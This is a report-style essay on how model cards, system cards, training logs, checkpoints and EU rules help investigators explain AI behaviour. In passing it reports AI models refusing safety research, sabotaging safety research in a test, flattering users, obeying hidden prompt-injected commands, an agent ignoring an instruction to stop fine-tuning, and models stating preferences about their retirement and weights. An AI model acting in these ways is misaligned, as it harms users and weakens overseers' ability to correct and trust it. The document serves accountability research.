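"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to explain why they chose their metrics and evaluation datasets, and ideally to describe the training data as fully as the evaluation data. But it says the training data description "may not be possible to provide in practice", for example because the data are proprietary, and that companies are not expected to reveal proprietary training techniques. A card can therefore follow the proposal and explain the developer's choice of tests without explaining its choice of training methods.

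"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The card gives the definition behind the training labels, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. It also shows that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth did much better. The developers explained in a separate publication how they had reduced the bias, so a reader with only the card would know that the program had improved but not what had changed.

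*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for data, modelled on the datasheets supplied with electronic components. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several would be useful after an incident, such as whether the creators removed anything or kept the raw data, and whether their cleaning software is still available.

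Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data and to answer them by hand as they work, partly so that they think about what they are doing. This would record many of the reasons for their choices while people still remembered them. However, a datasheet is not meant to track where data came from or which version is which, and it does not prove what a dataset contains. It also describes only one dataset. Anthropic traced its models' refusals to help with safety research to an imbalance between datasets, which even a perfect datasheet for each one could have left out.

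When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped together. After advice from lawyers, the researchers replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones. This probably also made the datasheet more useful to investigators, because a fact about how a company collected its data is better evidence than the company's opinion that it obeyed the law.

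### System cards in 2026

System cards have grown far beyond one or two pages. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing consultancy, counted six pages of assessment in the Claude 3.5 card from June 2024 and more than 200 in the Claude Mythos Preview card from April 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 recent cards, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, is 319 pages long. Both are configurations of one model. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to selected partners, and Fable 5 is a public version with extra safeguards. Most of a card like this reports tests carried out before release, on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and resistance to manipulation. Much less of it describes how the company made the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education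 company DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these documents, heads his notes on the first section of November's card "The Usual Model Training Summary" and devotes most of his headings to test results.

Test results can still help an investigator, for example by showing that a developer had seen a behaviour before release, but readers have to look for them carefully. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. The card reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research.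 According to Simula, the card gives this result little prominence, placing it beneath a reassuring headline.

Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results, because those results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable through the API. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions that ended up in the training data, though it still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did.

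The review criticises a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An investigator looking into a poor answer could read everything the user saw and find no sign of the safeguard, so in this case the system card is better evidence than the conversation.

### How complete the documents are

Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and found that 67 per cent had a card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. Popular models are more likely to have one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, but the cards varied greatly in quality and structure.

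The better cards tend to cover what a user needs to run and compare models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored a sample of 100 cards, by hand or machine, against 11 categories. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how to make sense of the model's workings. These cards would therefore be more useful to an engineer trying to get an old model running than to someone trying to explain what it did.

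*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tried to turn Hugging Face's pages into bills of materials, which are standardised inventories of what went into a model. Across 97,940 records, the average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and model-card documentation was one of the weakest parts. Models with better cards had much higher total scores (a correlation of 0.89), partly because the card counts towards the total.

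Developers have some incentive to write cards for prospective users. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. Developers get no similar reward for helping a future investigator, and a company that describes its model's risks may make itself easier to sue.

Large companies publish more than a typical developer on Hugging Face, but not about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using any public information and reports that seven of the companies prepared for the index. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so the fall partly reflects a harder test.

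Scores were lowest for properties of the training data, such as its size and the languages and subjects it covers. Companies satisfied 15 per cent of these indicators on average, and eight of the 13 satisfied none. They averaged 31 per cent on indicators about how they acquired the data. This group includes the instructions that companies give to people who write training examples, which could help explain a model's unwanted behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators about data, computing power, training methods and other resources.

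IBM scored all 34, so a company can publish this information and stay in business. But IBM may have had less to lose. It put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, and the companies that had probably spent the most on computing power were also the most secretive about it.

### Corrections and old versions

Developers do correct system cards after release. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a list of changes. Anthropic had mistakenly labeled figures in three sections "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It had given the effort setting for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, as "max" instead of "high", so anyone who tried to repeat that result from the original card would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic also changed its description of one set of safeguards.

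Some corrections appear only in a document about a different model, including the correction of one of the two errors that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward signal. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, partly because of what it had learned from the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. An investigator studying an older model should also read the cards for its successors.

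It is less clear whether cards stay available after a model is withdrawn. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, by the software company Bike4Mind, notes that the system card remained online after a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June. The card's continued availability is only weak evidence about retirement, because Anthropic was trying to restore access to the models. Bike4Mind keeps its own copy of the card anyway.

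Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update the model card with each release, but none of their suggested sections covers what will happen to old cards. The datasheet includes a question about whether older versions of a dataset will remain available. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not disclosed how they number and withdraw model versions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports link to archived copies of each tool's documentation from the time of the incident. Investigators should do the same with model and system cards, since the version online may no longer be the one users could read at the time.

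### Eight questions from real investigations

The table lists eight questions from the investigations described earlier. It assumes a model card with every section filled in and a system card about as detailed as Anthropic's recent ones.

| Question | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Did training use people's ratings? (GPT-4o's flattery) | Yes, under model details | Yes, if it describes the training stages |
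| Which reward signal favoured "goblin"? (GPT-5.4) | No | No |
| Which examples passed the habit on? (GPT-5.5) | No, the data section is only an outline | No |
| Which version was the user talking to? (GPT-4o) | Partly: it dates a version but does not show who had it | Partly, for the same reason |
| Could the reward signal depend on the model's reasoning? (Opus 4.6) | No | Partly: the card disclosed one of two errors |
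| Where did "Jones Foods" come from? (Opus 4.6) | No | Yes, with the help of an earlier model's card |
| Did Copilot recognise the hidden commands and obey anyway? (EchoLeak) | No | No: tests show how often a model obeys, not why |
| Did a faulty server spoil the answer? (Claude, August 2025) | No | No, the fault came after release |

An investigator can fully answer one question from the model card and two from the system card. Even these answers are less certain in practice, because only about half of the companies in the transparency index disclosed the stages of their models' training.

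A card written for a launch cannot cover a server fault or an update that comes months later. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need to know how a developer changed a system's design after deployment and who approved the changes.

Most of the answers missing from the table are facts that somebody could have written down, such as which version a user had or which server handled a request. The exception is the reward signal's preference for goblins, which nobody knew about at launch. All of the missing answers could be put into words. But the choice of questions favours documents, because each question has a definite answer. An experienced engineer's sense that a strange test result was worth pursuing would be harder to write down.

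### Whether a document can carry tacit knowledge

According to an old argument, no document can be complete, because a written rule does not tell its reader how to apply it. Someone labelling comments with the definition of toxicity in Mitchell and colleagues' sample card still has to decide what counts as unreasonable. If the company added examples, the labeller would have to decide which one a new comment most resembled. More instructions would raise the same problem, so people eventually have to rely on judgement that nobody has written down. Polanyi made this point about teaching, and Naur about programs.

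The transparency index gives a rough idea of how much this matters when people are careful. Each indicator came with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about one in ten. They settled these disagreements by discussion, but a reader cannot discuss a document with authors who have left. Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information. It found a lot that people had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and the team often needed deep expertise to tell the difference.

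A more hopeful reading of the same figures is that better wording may have reduced the need for unwritten judgement. The team had made many of the criteria more specific for this edition, and the scorers agreed nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent in the two earlier editions. But the scorers were colleagues, and a stranger who read the same criteria ten years later might agree with them less often.

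An investigator can reply that this argument sets too high a standard. Retraining the model requires the builders' skill, but explaining what it did only requires choosing between rival explanations. One fact may be enough for that. For example, the pretraining dates of two Claude models showed that their pretraining data could not have included accounts of the blackmail test. Mitchell and colleagues similarly wanted the card to give the model's date so that readers could work out which data and techniques were available at the time. Ezell and colleagues point out that if investigators know a developer used reinforcement learning from human feedback, they know to check whether the feedback was biased or tampered with.

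Records can also reveal some of the judgement that nobody wrote down. The definition of toxicity does not show how labellers understood "unreasonable", but a few thousand of their labels would, even if none of them could have explained their understanding.

Documents can help rule out a cause, but confirming one from them is much harder. Physicists could use old design papers to calculate the force on the Pioneer probes, but nobody can calculate from a description of a reward signal what habits a model will learn. A card that mentions a suspicious reward therefore gives the investigator something to test, and the test may require the reward code or the weights.

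Ruling out a cause can also take more knowledge than it seems to. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, but had already tested it on some users. If a user had received flattering answers on 20 April, an investigator could not rule out the update from its release date alone, and would also need to know whether that user was in the test. An investigator who did not know that companies test updates this way might never think to ask.

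The argument about rules is therefore right that documents need a skilled reader, but that reader need not have worked on the model. Engineers at many companies know how developers test updates, and any of them could have spotted the problem with the date. Because people across the profession share this knowledge, it can outlast the team that built a particular model. It may still fade if the industry changes its methods, and an investigator reading a 2026 card twenty years later could have more trouble filling in what seemed too obvious to explain when it was written.

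## Archiving the training run and the builders' reasons

If a laboratory kept the working records of a training run, including the notes its engineers wrote for one another, it could give a later investigator much more information than a model card does. Commercial developers mostly keep such records private, but several open projects have published theirs, and outsiders have tried to use them.

### Meta's logbook

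In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with the log its engineers had kept while training it. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the log is 114 pages long and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company wanted other researchers to build on its work and see how much computing power and human effort that work had taken.

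The formal paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), covers the same two months in about a page. It reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Several times the model's prediction error, or loss, shot up and did not come down. The engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They also tried replacing the algorithm that updates the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. The paper refers readers to the log for the exact details of another change.

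One log entry, quoted in an online discussion that nharada started, records that the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster". The paper mentions failing hardware but not this mistake. The deletion probably had no effect on how the finished model behaves, though a change of algorithm might have. Another participant in the discussion concluded from the log that teams often swap algorithms partway through a run and seldom report it.

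Even the 114-page log leaves gaps. Lockwood points out that the run lasted 63 calendar days, but the lead author, Susan Zhang, gives 56. He had not searched the log for the missing week. A more important gap is in the paper. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because some of them made a smaller model unstable or "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". If OPT-175B turned out to be oddly ignorant of some subject, an investigator would want to know what "unsuitable" meant.

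### Checkpoints that strangers can test

Saved checkpoints help show when a behaviour began. The Pythia models, released in 2023, come with checkpoints from throughout their training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 of them, from before the first training step to step 143,000. If a behaviour persists once it appears, an investigator can find the interval in which it began by testing about five of the 27, halving the range each time. If it comes and goes, the investigator needs to test all 27.

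LLM360, another project from 2023, released checkpoints of two models of the same size, Amber and Crystal. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses both because Amber's training data were mainly ordinary language and Crystal's were largely code, so researchers can compare them to study how the data affect what a model learns first.

The OLMo project publishes more of the data. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the project promises to release every intermediate checkpoint of its latest generation, the tokens used to train the base model, and the larger pools of text from which the developers selected them. The first-stage pool alone holds 9 trillion tokens. An outsider can compare a pool with the final selection to see what the developers left out, which the training data alone would not show.

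Outsiders have also found mistakes in these archives. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a study of when models acquire biases, compared the files of several OLMo 2 models using hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file that in practice change whenever the file does. The main version of the 13-billion-parameter base model matched two checkpoints, one labeled as coming from the first stage of training and the other from the second. At least one label is therefore probably wrong. A researcher who trusted both would conclude that the model had not changed over thousands of training steps.

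Restarts can mislead an investigator too. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, they abandon everything that came after it, and the new attempt may reuse the same step numbers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 267 sudden rises in loss during the first phase of training a model with 375 billion parameters, 184 of them on attempts that were later abandoned. The run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times and got past the trouble only after going back another 500 steps. An investigator who did not know which attempt led to the released weights might blame an event that never affected those weights.

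### Marin's account of its own mistakes

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, records failed experiments as well as successful ones. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, and on most days only one person kept the run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

The loss spiked throughout the early part of the run, and after about 80,000 steps it stopped recovering. In a log begun during the run, Marin wrote of the spike that would not recover, "I dunno why." Marin fixed the problem with QK-Norm, a change to the model's attention mechanism that keeps certain internal values from growing too large. Other teams had already recommended QK-Norm, but Marin wrote in the log that the team had been "too proud, too foolish to try". In a later retrospective, Marin admits to having had "some hubris" after training a smaller model without it.

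The differences between the two accounts show why an archive should keep both. According to the log, overconfidence came from trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters, while the retrospective mentions the 8-billion-parameter model and the 70-billion trial. The loss caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens according to the log, and after about 10 billion according to the retrospective. The retrospective also reports that staff accidentally switched off one of their protections against spikes for several thousand steps, which may have made the trouble worse. The settings would show that the protection was off, but only a person could explain that this was an accident.

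Another of Marin's mistakes shows why an archive needs the data as well as the code. Late in training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics problems, but it did much better with a differently formatted prompt. Staff found that one of their mathematics datasets had included the test questions. They had already changed the code to leave out that file, but the cluster was still using a copy of the data from before the change. The copied questions lacked the calculation marks that appear in the standard prompt, so training on them had lowered the model's score with that prompt. An investigator with only the corrected code would have ruled out the real cause.

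Staff retrained from an earlier checkpoint with different mathematics data, and the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. Because they replaced the whole dataset, the improvement does not show how much of the problem the leaked questions caused. The model had also done badly on a second mathematics test, for which Marin had no reason to suspect a leak.

The same stretch of training exposed a fault in how the software shuffled the data. For a dataset of *N* blocks, the block used at position *x* was:

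*p*(*x*) = (*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *N*

Here "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*, and *a* and *N* have no common factor. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With *a* = 1 the blocks stay in their original order, and in a huge dataset a fairly small *a* still puts similar texts close together. Marin suspected this was the cause when the training loss shifted near step 190,000 while the loss on separate test data stayed the same. Marin switched to a better method, and the shift did not recur.

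The old formula mixed the data badly, but it is ideal for an archive because three numbers are enough to recover the order of the whole dataset. Google Developers Blog's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* explains that Marin's software can also retrieve any batch of training data on request. An investigator who saw a model change at a particular step could therefore read the text it was learning from at that step.

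These records cover pretraining much better than the stages that caused the goblins and the flattery. OPT-175B was only a pretrained model, and Marin had not yet turned its 32-billion-parameter model into an assistant when it wrote the retrospective. OLMo 2 includes post-training checkpoints, but none of these projects had to combine feedback from hundreds of millions of users with a dozen other signals, as the developer of a popular chatbot may.

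### What a usable archive would contain

The following specification combines what the open projects keep with what investigators of commercial models have needed.

| Item | What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Final weights, plus checkpoints at regular intervals and at each change of stage, with a hash for every file | When did the behaviour first appear? |
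| Training data | The exact tokens and their order, or an index giving each document's source and hash | Had the model seen this text? |
| Code and settings | The code as it ran at each stage, library versions and random seeds | What was the training doing at that step? |
| Reward signals | Reward code, grader models and their prompts, the weight of each signal, and instructions to human raters | What did training encourage? |
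| Rollouts | Every attempt at a random sample of tasks, with each signal's separate score | How did the behaviour spread during training? |
| Evaluation results | Prompts, full answers and scores, including those of rejected versions | What did the developer know before release? |
| Change log | Every restart, abandoned attempt and change of plan, with its date, author and reason | Why did the run depart from the plan? |
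| Serving configuration | Dated system prompts, filters, settings and model versions, and which users received them | What was the user talking to? |

A list of web addresses is not a substitute for the training data. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) warns that downloading the data again breaks exact reproduction, since pages change. An index of hashes lets a developer confirm that a particular document was in the data without storing the text. It cannot help an investigator find similar documents, because changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. If the developer publishes one hash of the entire index when it releases the model, anyone can later check whether the index has changed.

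Checkpoints can be further apart if the developer can repeat the training exactly. Marin kept a permanent checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, or every 84 to 336 billion tokens depending on the batch size. That is far too much text to search for the source of one behavior. With the exact code, data and settings, an investigator could restart from the nearest checkpoint and save new ones more often. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a way to check that a restarted run matches the original. Engineers completed a small model's training in seven segments, each repeating some steps of the previous one, and compared hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. The same check on a commercial model could require thousands of chips that are no longer made.

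Reward signals often depend on another model. If a laboratory uses a language model as a grader and later deletes it, the grader's prompt will show what staff asked for but not which answers the grader preferred. The archive therefore has to include the grader's weights, and perhaps the weights of the model that produced the grader's training data.

A laboratory would need to keep a random sample of at least 30,000 rollouts to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one episode affected by the smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6's training. But OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins by comparing many attempts at the same task, and a random sample of rollouts would contain few attempts at any one task. A laboratory should therefore pick tasks at random from every training environment and keep all the attempts at each.

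Software can write part of the change log, but people still have to supply the reasons. *Interactive Training* (2025) presents a tool that lets people adjust a run in progress and logs every intervention so that others can replay it.

### What it would cost

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, because common training algorithms also keep two running averages for every weight. If the software stores all three numbers at four bytes each, as Marin's does, the checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes.

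The table assumes that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, that each token takes four bytes, and that the model used 20 trillion tokens in pretraining and 10 trillion in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure was Redwood Research's guess for one OpenAI model.

| Item | Terabytes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 | $480 |
| 100 earlier checkpoints, weights only | 200 | $48,000 |
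| 10 checkpoints from which training can resume | 120 | $28,800 |
| Pretraining tokens | 80 | $19,200 |
| All rollouts | 40 | $9,600 |
| Code, logs, settings and notes | 1 | $240 |
| Total | 443 | $106,320 |

A second copy would double the total cost, and slower storage could cut it by a factor of ten. Checkpoints account for almost three quarters of the cost, so a laboratory could save money by keeping fewer of them and still store every rollout.

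Keeping the model in service costs much more. An operator has to hold all 2 terabytes in the memory of specialised chips. Sixteen chips with 192 gigabytes each would be enough and leave some room for working memory. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $420,000 a year, nearly 900 times as much as storing the final weights and four times as much as the whole archive. This pays for a single copy of the model, and a public service might need thousands.

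*Model weight preservation*, an essay from Meditations on Digital Minds on the ethics of keeping weights, gives a rougher comparison based on estimates from three chatbots. All three put the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under $100 a year, and they estimated that keeping all the hardware the model runs on would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even if these were wrong by a factor of a thousand, storing the weights would still cost far less than keeping the hardware.

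An investigator needs the model running only some of the time, and renting the same sixteen chips for a week would cost about $8,000. Staff would probably be the larger expense, since somebody has to organise the records and make sure the old software still runs. One full-time engineer would cost more than all the storage.

### Recording the reasons

Engineers can preserve the reasons for a choice in a decision record, a short dated note of what they chose, why, and what else they considered. Marin keeps something similar in its public index, *Selected Experiment Reports*, which links many choices to a discussion, a report and a one-line conclusion. The conclusion on tokenizers is that Llama 3's "is the best". Marin's retrospective on the 8-billion-parameter model explains that "best" meant Llama 3's tokenizer beat two others on a measure of how well a model compresses text. Without that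 explanation, a reader might assume that Marin had tested it on other things, such as arithmetic or foreign languages.

The index covers only choices that led to an experiment or a report. Teams rarely run an experiment before deciding to leave something out, so an index like this is likely to miss decisions such as Marin's initial choice not to use QK-Norm. It also helps to record when a choice had little reason behind it. Marin writes that it set the extra weight for some high-quality datasets "more or less arbitrarily", a note that could save an investigator days of looking for a rationale.

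Developers have also tried having AI agents keep decision records when they train other models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives its agent a template to fill in after every round of work, with fields for what prompted the round, what the agent consulted, the method, the settings and the results. The agent must also log failed rounds.

Even a completed record may not explain what happened next. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents kept an append-only journal. During one run, the journal contained a note that further fine-tuning had stopped helping, and an evaluator wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), but the agent kept fine-tuning. Anyone reading the journal later should check it against the commands the agent ran.

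Predictions recorded before training are useful because they show what the builders expected, unaffected by hindsight. Before launching a large training run in 2026, Marin publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was slightly lower, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). A laboratory could do the same for behaviour by writing down what it expects each new reward signal to change. If OpenAI had done this for its Nerdy personality, an investigator could have confirmed from the prediction that nobody expected goblins, without spending time looking for someone who had.

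Records also need to be easy to search. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, groups them by family in its main chapters to help readers understand them, and adds a plain index for readers who have only a symptom and need to look it up "at 2 a.m." An investigator also starts from a symptom and will not know the name of the project or the team that dealt with it.

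The exit interviews, hand-over periods and rehearsals described here are proposals, although laboratories may already do something similar in private. The weapons laboratories videotaped retired staff, but an AI laboratory would do better to interview people within weeks of a model's launch, before they start to confuse it with the next one. The interviewer could open the change log and ask about particular entries, such as why the team restarted at that point, what they tried first, and which result still bothers them. People should answer before they see what their colleagues have said, so that disagreements might reveal an error shared by the whole company.

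A hand-over works best if the successor does some of the work while the person leaving watches. For example, the successor might try to explain an old test result from the files and discover which files are missing. Engineers who take turns supervising a run, as Meta's did, have a similar reason to write clear notes, because a colleague will need them the next day.

In a rehearsal, people who did not build a model would try to explain a known oddity from the archive alone. Marin's low mathematics score would make a good exercise. The organisers would remove the retrospective and any discussion of the answer, then give one team only the code and another team the code and the cached data. The first team might well declare that the test questions had never been in the training data. The organisers should count confident wrong answers like this separately from failures to answer, because they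 do more harm in a real inquiry. They should choose an oddity that nobody has written about in public, in case a participant or an AI assistant already knows the explanation.

Auditing games are similar to rehearsals, but they test the investigators' methods rather than the records. The bias researchers who discovered OLMo 2's confusing labels accidentally came closer to a rehearsal. Using only the public archive, they found a fault in it while the people who could correct it were still working on OLMo. The main reason to hold a rehearsal early is that the builders can still fill in whatever is missing.

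### Interviews with retiring models

Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them, but the transcripts do not replace interviews with staff. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to a particular model. Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring and asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

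These answers are evidence of how the models describe themselves, not of how Anthropic trained them. Training adjusts a model's weights without giving it a memory of the process. If a model says something correct about its training, it most likely learned it from a text or from the interviewer. Anthropic's staff told Opus 3 about its deployment and how users responded before it gave some of its reflections. Anthropic cautions that the setting, the model's trust in the company, and its belief that the interview is genuine can all bias its answers.

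An investigator could still use the transcripts to check a restored model. If staff recorded the exact prompts and settings, the investigator could load the preserved weights years later, run the same prompts many times and compare the answers with those in the transcripts. A consistent difference would suggest that part of the serving stack had changed.

A model's wishes may also conflict with an investigator's needs. *Model weight preservation* reports that instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. A laboratory that wanted to respect this could modify a copy, but it would still have to keep the original unchanged for investigators to have useful evidence.

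### Objections to keeping so much

The most serious objection to keeping the weights is the risk of theft. Olle Häggström, a mathematician quoted in the same essay, imagines a laboratory discovering that a deployed model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He thinks keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Meditations on Digital Minds finds this fairly convincing and suggests that promises to preserve weights should include exceptions for safety.

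A laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping the archive offline and encrypted, and by splitting the key so that no one person can open it. These measures would hardly inconvenience an investigator who needs the weights once every several years. If the danger is still too great, the laboratory could run every test it can think of, then delete the weights and keep the other records. Investigators could no longer run new tests on the model, but they could still search the training data and examine the reward code. Those records also carry some risk, since a full set of data, code and settings would help a well-funded group build a similar model.

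Personal data are a problem throughout the archive. OPT-175B's training text included conversations from Reddit, and a chatbot's records may contain users' medical or sexual histories. Developers could replace such text with hashes, but anyone who guesses a short piece of text, such as a phone number, can hash the guess and check for a match. Removing names may not be enough either. Meta's log refers to its cloud supplier only as "CSP", yet Lockwood identified it as Microsoft's Azure from technical terms and a related logbook. It is safer to keep sensitive material in a separate store with few authorised readers and a fixed deletion date, even though some questions will be unanswerable after that date.

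Copyright raises a similar difficulty, because the exact training data may include books and articles that the developer had no permission to keep. An index avoids storing the text, but investigators cannot use it for text matching or influence functions. The OLMo project publishes its training tokens, but it chose its sources with publication in mind. A company that did not choose its sources this way could leave a sealed copy of the data with an independent custodian, if the law allows the company to keep a copy.

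Engineers may write less if they expect a lawyer to read their notes. Marin's staff could call themselves proud and foolish in public because they had little to lose, but an employee of a company facing lawsuits would be unwise to do the same. A template limited to the options, the evidence and the choice would protect engineers from having their jokes used against them, but it would probably also exclude some of the doubts that investigators most want to read, such as "I dunno why". However, a company that keeps poor records may be unable to show that it had a good reason for a decision that later looks careless.

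Finally, the files may last longer than the software that can open them. Marin's retrospectives depend on charts and discussions hosted by other companies, which may not exist in twenty years. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logs, already links to backup copies of most of them. An AI archive also needs someone to keep copying the files to newer storage, as Larry Kellogg did with the Pioneer readings.

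Copying a model does not show whether it still runs, but a test used by engineers at Argonne could be adapted to check this. Whenever they update their training software, they run a short job and check that the loss, the size of the weight adjustments and the peak memory use exactly match earlier values. A laboratory could store one such job with each archived model and repeat it every year. Yearly tests could catch a mismatch while somebody who remembers the old system might still be around to ask.

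## What regulators, courts and outside investigators can demand

Even if a developer keeps a complete archive of a retired model, outsiders can't use it to explain the model without the developer's permission or a legal right to the evidence. That right is of little use if the developer has already deleted the evidence.

### Documents required in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police. An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk rules, so an investigator looking into a death like Sam Nelson's would rely mostly on the rules for general-purpose models.

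According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. An annex to the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents, which include the key design choices, the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for.

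The reasons would be especially useful to an investigator because training files rarely contain them. But even an accurate account of them would not explain a behavior nobody expected, such as the repeated mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models.

Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risks. Anyone can run such a model years later, but its builders may never have recorded why they made it as they did.

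Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a documentation form. *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists the form's headings, which include the training process, the data, and the computing power and energy used. According to the *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office receives the information meant for it only if it makes a request that states a legal basis and a purpose. Until the Office makes that request, the developer may hold the only copy.

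Under the final *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after they put the model on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.1 for one year, so the period for that model ends in 2035 instead of 2036. If a model stayed on sale for nine years, its developer could discard the old versions a year after withdrawing it.

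### Access to the weights

The Commission can also request access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks or, if the documents are not enough, to check that the provider has obeyed the Act. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may specify how fast the model must run, and may order the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

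With this much access, evaluators could do most of what Anthropic's staff did when they re-ran Mythos 5. However, the regulation does not require providers to keep the weights of withdrawn models, and the Commission cannot evaluate a model whose weights have been deleted. A single death also might not count as a systemic risk, so the Commission might have to justify the evaluation as a check on the provider's compliance.

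The Commission has five years from the offending conduct to impose a fine. Steps such as requesting documents restart this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The ten-year document retention period is therefore about as long as the longest investigation is likely to need.

These rules may never apply to GPT-4o. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and plans to withdraw the last two dated versions from its API in January 2027, seven months before the deadline.

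### Questioning the staff

Documents and weights leave out what a model's builders remember, and the European Commission has only limited power to question the builders. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information about a general-purpose model goes to the company. The company's authorised representatives reply, or its lawyers may reply for them. A company can give a wrong answer without knowing it, as Anthropic did when it first answered METR about the training of Opus 4. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect information, which gives the company a reason to check before replying, but its representatives and lawyers can only pass on what somebody there still knows.

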